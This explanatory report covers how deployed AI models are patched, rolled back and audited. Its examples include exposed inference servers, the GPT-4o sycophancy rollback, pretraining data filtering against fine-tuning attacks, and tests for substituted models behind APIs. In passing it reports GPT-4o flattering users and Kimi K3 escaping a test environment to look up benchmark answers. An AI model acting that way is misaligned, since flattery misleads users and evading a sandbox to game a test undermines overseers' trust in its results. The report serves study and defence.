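The security company Rapid7 scanned the internet for open AI servers on 10 November 2026. It read each server's list of installed models and sent the models no prompts. Cornelißen reports that it found 7,675 open Ollama servers, with Germany ahead of China and the United States. On 4,209 of them, or 54.8%, the list contained entries that appeared to come from outsiders. Some had names that looked like an intruder's marker, and others came from a bare IP address or a throwaway download site. On 55 servers, the entries contained encoded paths to files such as password lists. These paths show which files the intruders wanted,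 but not whether they obtained them. Rapid7 couldn't tell which version the servers ran, so the scan doesn't show how many were missing patches.

Other counts are much larger or cover different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, recorded a cumulative 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, but 36% of them appeared only once. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found 12,269 in February. Rapid7's figure is lower, but the two companies may have searched different addresses and ports, so the difference may not mean that owners have since closed thousands of ports. Censys (2026) reported that exposed AI infrastructure grew 63% in nine months. Its July count of 267,915 servers includes 113,926 running n8n, a tool that connects AI models to other software, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical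 Flaw* (Hinton, 2026).

Rapid7's figure is the most useful of these for judging how many Ollama servers are open on a given day. It excludes other inference servers, so the total for self-hosted models must be higher.

### A patch week at the insurer

Suppose the insurer runs its open-weight model on four servers with Ollama 0.17.0, and the warning about CVE-2026-7482 appears on a Monday morning.

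The insurer's response depends on an inventory made earlier. For each machine, the inventory must list the versions of the driver, container software, inference server and gateway, the hashes of the model files, and whether `trust_remote_code` is on. It must also cover forgotten trial servers. Cornelißen suggests using an outside network, such as a phone's hotspot, to request the model list from each address. If the list comes back, the server is open. A timeout doesn't prove that it is closed, because the server may still answer on another port or over IPv6. Even careful administrators who use the popular firewall tool `ufw` can expose a server by accident, because Ollama's sample command for Docker, a common container program, opens the port beyond the machine, and Docker routes the traffic around `ufw`.

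An employee who follows Ollama's announcements compares the warning with the inventory and finds that all four servers need the patch. The insurer next needs to find out who can reach them. If one is open to the internet, the insurer should close the port at once, which takes minutes and requires no test of the model.

On Monday afternoon, the team installs the new version on a spare machine and runs 200 old claims through both versions. The answers may differ even though the weights are the same, because the new version can round numbers or format the prompt differently. The team checks that the summaries still contain the injuries and dates, and that the assistant hasn't become much slower. Changing the weights would require wider tests.

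On Tuesday, one of the four servers gets the update and handles a tenth of the claims staff's requests. If errors don't increase by the evening, the other three get it on Wednesday morning. This schedule just about meets the 48 hours that ETSI's example allows for critical flaws.

The insurer keeps the old container image so that it can roll back within minutes if the update fails. Rolling back also restores the flaw, so the insurer should do it only if only the claims assistant can reach the servers. Otherwise, it should let the handlers read the files themselves for a day.

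A patch doesn't remove an intruder who already has access. If the insurer finds a model on the server that nobody can explain, deleting the model isn't enough, and Rapid7 advises treating the machine as compromised. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the machine and saving the evidence, then replacing every password and key it could reach, and finally rebuilding it.

### When the creator does the patching

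The insurer would have spent none of that week on the inference server if it had used the creator's own service. If a researcher reports a flaw privately, the creator can also update its machines before the flaw becomes public, so its customers have no exposure window.

The drawback is that the insurer can't see the patching. It doesn't know which inference server the creator runs, so it can't look up the version in the CVE catalogue. It also can't test an update first or postpone it until after a busy week. If the summaries come out slightly different one day, the insurer can't tell from the API whether a patch caused the change. It has to rely on an audit for proof that the creator patched on time.

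Public scans can't show which approach leads to faster patching in practice. Outsiders can often read version numbers from exposed servers, but not from machines behind a commercial gateway, so the scans cover some of the worst self-hosted deployments and almost none of the rented services. Many of the exposed machines also aren't run by companies like the insurer. SentinelLABS traced 56% of the Ollama hosts it studied to fixed-access telecom networks, which include home internet connections.

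The scans do show that owners can be slow to upgrade. Hinton reports that the median exposed n8n server was 103 releases behind, or about four months, and that 76% of the servers with a readable version had at least one critical flaw. Owners of Cleo, a file-transfer program, upgraded mainly after bad news. In a typical month, 1.9% of the servers upgraded. After a critical flaw became public, the rate rose to 38.4%, and after a second fix and reports of attacks, 63% upgraded by January. Neither program is an inference server, but an inference server that a small team installed and then left alone is unlikely to be patched faster. The average company probably gets shorter exposure windows by renting. The insurer can match that only if it pays people to do the work every week, even when nothing seems wrong.

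### Shorter deadlines after November 2026

A month-long exposure window is more dangerous if attackers can easily search the whole internet. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), is about "agentic offensive frameworks", which use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses and were intended for authorised security tests.

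According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that attackers with AI tools work faster and search more thoroughly than those without, at little cost. The weaknesses are old, but an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

The insurer can't work out from "a marked rise" how many days to cut from its deadlines, but a simple calculation shows why they should be shorter. Suppose an unpatched server that anyone can reach has a 1% chance of a successful attack each day. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If the daily chance rises to 5%, the server reaches the same 26% in about six days. Both daily rates are invented, but they show how a deadline that once seemed prudent can become much too long even if the software hasn't changed.

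The NCSC seems to have reached a similar conclusion. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

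With only hours to patch, the insurer has little time for its tests, and the number of patches is growing too. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in the previous month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). No claims department can replay 200 files by hand for every patch, so the insurer would have to automate the comparison and have people review only the updates that change the answers.

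Flaws also shouldn't all have the same patching deadline. A critical flaw in a server that strangers can reach justifies closing the port immediately and patching the same day, even if the assistant is offline for the afternoon. If only the claims assistant can reach the server, an attacker needs another way in first, so taking two days to test the patch is easier to justify. The NCSC judged that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. For a claims assistant that only employees use, that practice starts with keeping the inference server off the public internet, which protects it even when a patch is late.

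## Changing a model's behaviour after deployment

None of the updates in the insurer's patch week changed the model's weights. Suppose the claims handlers now notice that when a doctor writes "suspected fracture", the assistant's summary sometimes omits "suspected", so the claimant seems to have a confirmed injury. This fault comes from the model's training, not from a line of code, and the weights that cause it also help produce its good summaries.

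A programmer who fixes a memory leak in an inference server can find the faulty lines, change them, run the attack again and explain why the bug is gone, although the new code may have bugs of its own. Patching the claims model usually only makes the error rarer. Nobody can yet read billions of weights and confirm that the model will never drop the word again, so the evidence that a patch worked comes from a sample of the model's answers.

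### Five kinds of change

Retraining changes the model's weights. The creator usually trains the existing model further on examples of the behaviour it wants, rather than starting from scratch. This can correct the unwanted behaviour itself, but it can also change anything else the model does.

The other options keep the current weights or restore earlier ones. The insurer could add a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each request) telling the model to keep every expression of doubt. It could add a safeguard classifier that compares each summary with the letter and holds back any that drop a word such as "suspected". If it had let the assistant approve small payments, it could withdraw that tool until the summaries improve. It could also roll back to an earlier version without the fault.

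| Change | Typical speed | Reach | Undoing it | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Days to months | Everyone who moves to the new weights | Restore the old weights, if somebody kept them | Any behaviour may change |
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Every request that carries the prompt | Restore the old text | The model may ignore the instruction or apply it too widely |
| Safeguard classifier | Minutes to adjust, weeks to build | All traffic that passes through it | Switch it off | It blocks some harmless requests |
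| Tool restriction | Minutes | One application | Restore the permission | The application does less, and the model still makes the error |
| Rollback | Minutes to a day or so | Everyone on the service, or one deployer's machines | Install the newer version again | Old faults return and improvements disappear |

On a rented service, the insurer controls its own instructions, its tools and any filter it has added. It can roll back the model only while the service still offers the old version. With open weights, it can make all five changes if it has the staff.

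In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) came closer to a patch in the ordinary sense. Their "policy patch" is a block of 50 artificial tokens, made of numbers rather than words, that the customer's software places before every prompt. They first train the block to reproduce answers from a safer reference model. They then show it pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the reference model, and train it to make the safer answer more likely. The original model's weights stay frozen. For Llama-2-7B, the patch adds about 200,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's weights, so the file could be smaller than a photo.

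The patched models came close to the reference models on toxicity and gender bias. A written instruction such as "Generate safe responses" had much less effect, which is a reason not to rely on a system prompt alone, though newer models tend to follow instructions better. A vendor could send the patch to every customer who runs the model locally. But the patch only makes bad answers less likely, and a customer who wants toxic output won't install it.

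### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI had to undo a change of this kind at very large scale. In less than a year, it had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The next update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early signs over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back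 GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that on Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

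OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) looked good, but none of those it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That is weak evidence against sycophancy, since people tend to like flattery, and the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the test results were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It also didn't announce the update beforehand, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

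OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but a sycophancy test mainly protects against a repeat of this fault. OpenAI had more general protection because it had kept the previous version and could restore it.

### ETSI's advice on major updates

Provision 5.4.1-2 of the ETSI standard recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests and evaluation. The old results may no longer hold, even if the creator meant to change only one behaviour.

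The GPT-4o update exposes two gaps in this advice. First, ETSI doesn't define "major", so a company that expects a subtle change may not think the provision applies. Second, the provision concerns security testing. OpenAI did run safety evaluations, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so a model that agrees too readily with an honest user could pass all of them.

As the claims assistant's Developer, the insurer should follow this advice when it replaces the underlying model. ETSI also requires it to tell the claims handlers before the switch (5.2.3-4) and recommends that it be able to restore a "known good state" (5.2.1-3.1). Creators should offer previews and versioned APIs (5.4.1-3), which let a customer try the new version while the old one still runs. They should also log changes to system prompts, but ETSI lets them decide whether to show customers the log (5.2.4-3),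 so a customer may not learn of a change.

### Testing the new version against the old

The insurer has 400 old claims with summaries that its handlers have checked. It runs both versions on all of them, and a handler marks each new summary as a pass or a fail without knowing which version wrote it.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 342 | 18 |
| **Old version fails** | 6 | 34 |

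The old version passes 360 claims (90%) and the new one 348 (87%), a net loss of 3 percentage points. To judge whether this could be luck, the insurer needs only the 24 claims on which the versions disagree. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 12 would go each way. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

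z = (18 − 6) / √(18 + 6) = 12 / 4.9 ≈ 2.4

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse on claims like these. The size of the loss is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5.4 points.

Testing both versions on the same claims removes the variation between easy and hard files from the comparison. If the insurer had tested each version on a different set of 400 claims and got the same pass rates, z would be only about 1.3, and the insurer could easily have dismissed the difference as noise.

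The insurer should then read the 18 failures. If the model dropped the word "suspected" in most of them, adding one sentence to the system prompt may be enough to fix them. The insurer would have to check the new prompt on other claims, because a prompt adjusted to these 400 will do better on them than on others. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on two runs. This produces flips in both directions, so it doesn't explain the 18 to 6 split, but any single failure might be due to chance. Running the 24 disputed claims several more times would help to separate random flips from consistent ones.

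Researchers call the 18 failures "negative flips". *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model! (2021)* found them in language models that classify text, even after very slight changes to training. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), Sheng and Lu studied real updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On HumanEval, a programming test, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems the study could use, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. In one general-knowledge example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version named the howler monkey.

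Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that would let a deployer send risky requests back to the old version. The new model's low confidence in its answer was the best sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. Measures of the difference between the two versions' word probabilities more often added useful information on harder maths and programming, but no sign was best for every task. To calculate these signs, the deployer has to keep both versions running and have access to the models' internal numbers, which closed APIs don't expose. An insurer with open weights could try this, but a customer of a rented service would have to rely on cruder rules, such as sending all letters about fractures to the old version.

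### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the insurer adds its sentence about doubt, tests 300 new letters and finds no dropped words. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 results without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of about 1% is still just plausible. At that rate, an insurer that summarises 2,000 such letters a week could get about 20 wrong summaries a week. To bring the highest plausible failure rate down to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

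The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten letters provide much less evidence than 300 different letters. The assumption fails for attackers, who keep searching until a jailbreak prompt works and then reuse it. A failure rate of one in a million on ordinary requests gives little protection if an attacker can find the one that fails. More trials would also not have helped OpenAI detect sycophancy if it didn't score the answers for it.

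### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o because every ChatGPT user depended on servers it controlled. Open-weight models have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Their creators can publish a better version and urge people to switch, but they can't make people install it or take back the copies they already have.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the model drew scrutiny the next month for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train a successor that doesn't do this, but it can't correct the copies of K3 on other people's machines.

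A licence can forbid misuse, but it is hard to enforce against someone the creator can't identify. Classifiers don't help much either, since anyone who runs the weights can leave them out. Honest users can also damage a safeguard without noticing. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. The insurer should therefore test for jailbreaks again after fine-tuning on old claims, even though nothing in those claims concerns safety.

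ETSI seems to recognise the difficulty, because it requires developers to supply security updates only "where possible". Developers must also have contingency plans for when they can't supply them (5.4.1-1.1). For released weights, the best plan is probably to do more of the work before release. Özcan and colleagues propose that creators publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

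### Safeguards built in before release

A creator can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning easily undoes this training, often within a few hundred steps. Each step adjusts the model's weights after processing one batch of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning dangerous material at all.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, first removing documents related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. A quick search picked out documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of the matches. The strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology, and no worse on unrelated subjects. They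 also resisted fine-tuning on threat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But none of their defences stopped an attacker who combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

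Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that an attack of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a high-end GPU, or $50 at current rental prices. The attacker also needs suitable text and some skill, and these may be a greater obstacle than the cost.

In their own experiment, they trained models of up to 3 billion weights on protein sequences instead of words, leaving out all viral proteins. These models were worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect grew with model size, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability almost completely, for at most about $80 of computing time. The cost rose steeply with model size, so the ability might be harder to restore in a much larger model, but the study has no figures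 beyond 3 billion weights.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a more active method that looks promising. Medical text was filtered out, and normal training was interrupted with steps that trained the model to predict such text poorly. At 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack, its cost would rise to about $1,000, which a criminal group could still afford. This is only a rough estimate, because the experiments used different models and subjects.

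These safeguards stop a casual user who downloads the model and asks a dangerous question, and they force everyone else to find data and learn to fine-tune. They are not enough on their own against someone prepared to do both.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied data removal to a far larger model. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. While the model ran only on Moonshot's own service, the company could correct a fault for every user at once.

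According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on general text. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this improvement to security-related content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general programming tasks.

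Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The original K3 succeeded on 33.3% of the tasks, the released model on 81%, and a version trained without the removal on 90.5%.

Without the removal, the new training would have added 57 percentage points to K3's score, and the removal reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but successes matter more to an attacker, and a model that exploits four out of five recent flaws is a powerful tool. The test also measured the model as Moonshot released it, not after somebody had fine-tuned it on hacking material. The experiments on smaller models give little reason to think that the reduction would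 survive such fine-tuning.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It didn't claim to have made the model harmless. By its own account, K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot also argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review.

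This argument about the extra harm from one release is reasonable, but it depends on what the other models allow. A closed model that scores higher may be protected by classifiers and account checks that its operator can tighten after an attack, while K3.1 Pro can run without them. Refusals offered little protection in its predecessor, K3. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In their simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

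Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the figures both with and without the data. Few creators have done so, and without the comparison outsiders would probably have assumed that removing the data had a much larger effect than it did.

### Central updates and local copies

The case for central updates is strongest when a fault lets users harm other people. If someone finds a prompt that makes a hosted model good at breaking into computer networks, the operator can block it the same day for every user, including those who would have refused the fix. With self-hosted models, each owner has to install the fix, and the people most likely to misuse a model have the least reason to do so. Even well-meaning owners are slow to update, as the months-old versions on many exposed servers show. By contrast, OpenAI's rollback reached hundreds of millions of people in about a day without requiring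 them to do anything.

But those same people had received the faulty update within two days, without asking for it or hearing about it in advance. A central operator spreads its mistakes as quickly as its corrections. A deployer with its own copy can test a new version for a month and reject it if it drops the word "suspected" more often. It also doesn't depend on one company staying in business or on one government's decisions. RTHK's *Moonshot hits AI mark with Kimi K3 launch* (2026) noted that the launch came only a month after the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A company running K3 on its own machines would have kept its assistant if a similar order had been made against Moonshot. Thousands of deployers may still run the same weights with the same fault, but one bad update can't reach them all overnight.

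Much of the disagreement arises because people have different faults in mind. If an insurer's claims assistant writes poor summaries, the insurer knows best whether a new version is an improvement and has good reason to want to control when it updates. But leaving that decision to everyone who holds a copy does not protect hospitals from a model that helps strangers break into their computer systems. This second kind of fault is the better argument against releasing the weights of very capable models, though it has little bearing on whether an insurer should run a less capable model whose weights are already public.

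A customer of a hosted service can get some of the benefits of a local copy by choosing a fixed, dated version and testing its successor before switching. The operator can still tighten the classifiers around that version in an emergency. This is probably the best compromise for the claims assistant, but it works only until the creator retires the old version, and the insurer has to trust that the version name it requests still refers to the same model.

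## Knowing which model is being served

"The same model" can mean that the request uses the same name, that the machine runs the same weights, or that the answers follow the same pattern. Answers that follow the same pattern may still differ in wording, because a model picks its words partly at random.

An operator can put new weights behind an old model name. The same weights can produce different answers if the operator stores them at lower precision, adds hidden instructions or changes the settings for choosing each word. Two sets of weights can also produce such similar answers that a test of reasonable size can't tell the models apart. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, therefore doesn't treat two hosts' models as identical just because their names match.

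### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, while an alias is a name that the operator can point at a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists releases or updates of the snapshot behind one alias, `chat-latest`, on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. A claims assistant built on `chat-latest` in early May would have changed models three times by mid-August with no change to the insurer's code. OpenAI recommends a named model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for production use.

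Some aliases are harder to spot because they look like model names. Requests for `gpt-5.6`, for example, go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged. In March it fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the model can use, and noted that some image tasks might improve. An insurer that had tested GPT-5.4 on scanned letters before the fix would have had out-of-date results.

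Microsoft makes a firmer promise about the models in its Foundry catalogue. Once a model is "generally available", its weights and API are fixed, and security patches to the runtime don't affect its outputs. The promise lasts until the model is retired, when some deployments switch to a newer one automatically. Preview models come with no such promise, so the insurer should avoid them for claims work.

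Microsoft's "don't affect outputs" promise makes more sense as a claim about the pattern of answers, since it can't mean that every answer stays the same word for word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. In one experiment the paper cites, a Qwen3 model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most likely next token, and still produced 80 different answers. The insurer would therefore need many samples to check Microsoft's promise.

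### Three bugs behind one name

Claude's answers got worse for some users in August 2025, although Anthropic had not intended to change the model. Anthropic's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem entirely to infrastructure bugs. The company was running Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimisations.

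On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock, the share peaked at 0.18%. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message.

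The other two bugs appeared in late August. A faulty setting on TPU servers sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so a few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. A change to the code that selects tokens then exposed a compiler bug that could make the server drop the most likely token. Anthropic had removed an older workaround that had been hiding the bug, because it believed the cause was gone. Neither problem affected Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

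Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic needed weeks to find the faults even with full access to the weights and servers, so a customer who sees only the answers is unlikely to be able to diagnose them. Because the effects varied by platform, the insurer should also test the model on the platform it uses.

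### A definition of service integrity

Zhou and colleagues turn the customer's expectation into two conditions, which together they call service integrity. For every request x in the workload 𝒳:

D(S(x), M∗(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

M∗ is the model in the contract and S is whatever actually answers. M∗(x) and S(x) are the probability distributions over the answers each could give to x, including any hidden reasoning. D measures the distance between these two distributions, and ε is the largest distance the parties accept as harmless, such as one caused by rounding. In the billing condition, τ_S(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price formula, and c(S, x) is the amount billed.

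Suppose the insurer asks for a one-word description of a fracture. The contracted model would answer "suspected" 90% of the time and "confirmed" 10%, but the model behind the API gives these answers 84% and 16% of the time. If D is half the sum of the absolute differences, it equals (0.06 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.06. This exceeds the agreed ε of 0.02, so the service fails, although any single reply of "suspected" would look normal. If the request used 2,000 tokens at €10 per million, the correct charge is €0.02, and a bill for €0.03 would break the billing condition.

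The definition also covers a less obvious kind of overcharging, in which a service pads its hidden reasoning with useless tokens. The bill would match the tokens used, but the padded reasoning would differ from what M∗ produces, so the service would still fail on distance.

This definition concerns behaviour, so a host can change the weights by compressing them and still meet it if its answers stay within ε. That seems right for a claims department, which cares about summaries, but it would not satisfy a researcher who needs to name the exact model in a publication. The parties must also agree on D and ε, and the definition applies to every request, although a customer can test only some of them.

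### Model equality testing

A customer can estimate the distance by sampling. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers who can run the reference weights themselves or get trustworthy samples from them. It works as follows:

1. The tester picks a set of prompts, such as 25 openings of Wikipedia articles.
2. For each prompt, the tester collects about ten answers from the reference weights and ten from the API, using the same settings. With 25 prompts, that makes 250 answers from each.
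3. The tester compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts the matches.
4. The test statistic is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average within the API's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups.
5. To find out how large the statistic can get by luck, the tester computes it many times for pairs of samples that both come from the reference weights. If the API's result is larger than 95% of these, the test flags the API.

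For example, suppose answers match at 30% of positions within each group but at only 24% between the groups. The statistic is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. If both groups came from the same model, answers would also match at about 30% of positions between the groups, and the statistic would be close to zero.

The power of a test is its chance of flagging an API that does differ. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which many people would consider harmless.

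The team then audited 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) from nine companies in summer 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models. The main test used 250 answers from each endpoint. The team also tested the smaller models on programming and general instruction tasks, with 200 answers each. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those generated with the weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. The audit's power was probably below 77.4%, because the rule was more lenient and the team had to compare characters instead of tokens.

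An endpoint can fail this audit because of compression, a watermark or a badly implemented setting, and the test can't distinguish between these causes, so a failure doesn't prove cheating. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a different model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team disclosed this and did not share the results with any provider before publication.

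### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Moonshot began checking other companies' copies of its open-weight Kimi models. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts of Kimi K2 matched only 61–72% of a reference version's tool-calling behaviour. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes differences between its own API and outside hosts as widespread, and traces many of the anomalies users reported to wrong settings. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it is useful that others can repeat its public tests, though a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

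The worst results come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it, often in regions the creators don't serve. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. They mainly used fingerprinting, which involves sending selected questions and comparing the answers with a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

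All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint, yet they scored about 37% on a medical exam on which Google's own API scored 84%. For an insurer that processes doctors' letters, this difference in accuracy matters more than whether the model is correctly named. The study could not establish the cause.

Zhang and colleagues also tried both methods on endpoints whose true model they knew. Fingerprinting missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the claimed model. Model equality testing missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67%. The study excluded documented channels such as Azure, so its failure rate can't be generalized to the large cloud platforms.

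A provider could also switch to a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this without accusing hosts that merely use different settings. Their method runs the genuine weights over each returned answer and measures how unlikely the text is under that model. Unusual settings shift all of a host's answers together, so the method adjusts one setting, the temperature, to remove any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely, since occasional substitution leaves a few of these.

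The team tested this method on 26 endpoints that, based on their documentation and a short check, appeared to serve the advertised model. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each endpoint. When 10% of 200 answers came from another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, while an adapted version of the 2024 equality test detected nothing. But in one setting, the method almost always missed a closely related older model, even when that model wrote a quarter of the answers. Because the study assumed that all 26 endpoints served the advertised model, it can't show how common substitution is.

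These audits covered different models, hosts and faults, so their failure rates don't show whether the market has improved since 2024.

### From file hashes to zero-knowledge proofs

An insurer that runs open weights can check the file's hash against the creator's. But people often download a compressed copy made by someone else, and its hash identifies only that person's file. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions research by Liu and Tsai, who repeat the compression and check whether the result matches the copy bit for bit. A match doesn't show that the compressed model works, so the insurer has to test that separately.

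On a rented service, the customer can't see the model file, so the provider has to supply evidence. In one method, the provider compresses some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, into a short fingerprint and sends it with the answer. A verifier who has the weights runs the same text through them, computes a fingerprint, and checks that the two match, allowing for rounding. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, this method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from just two output tokens.

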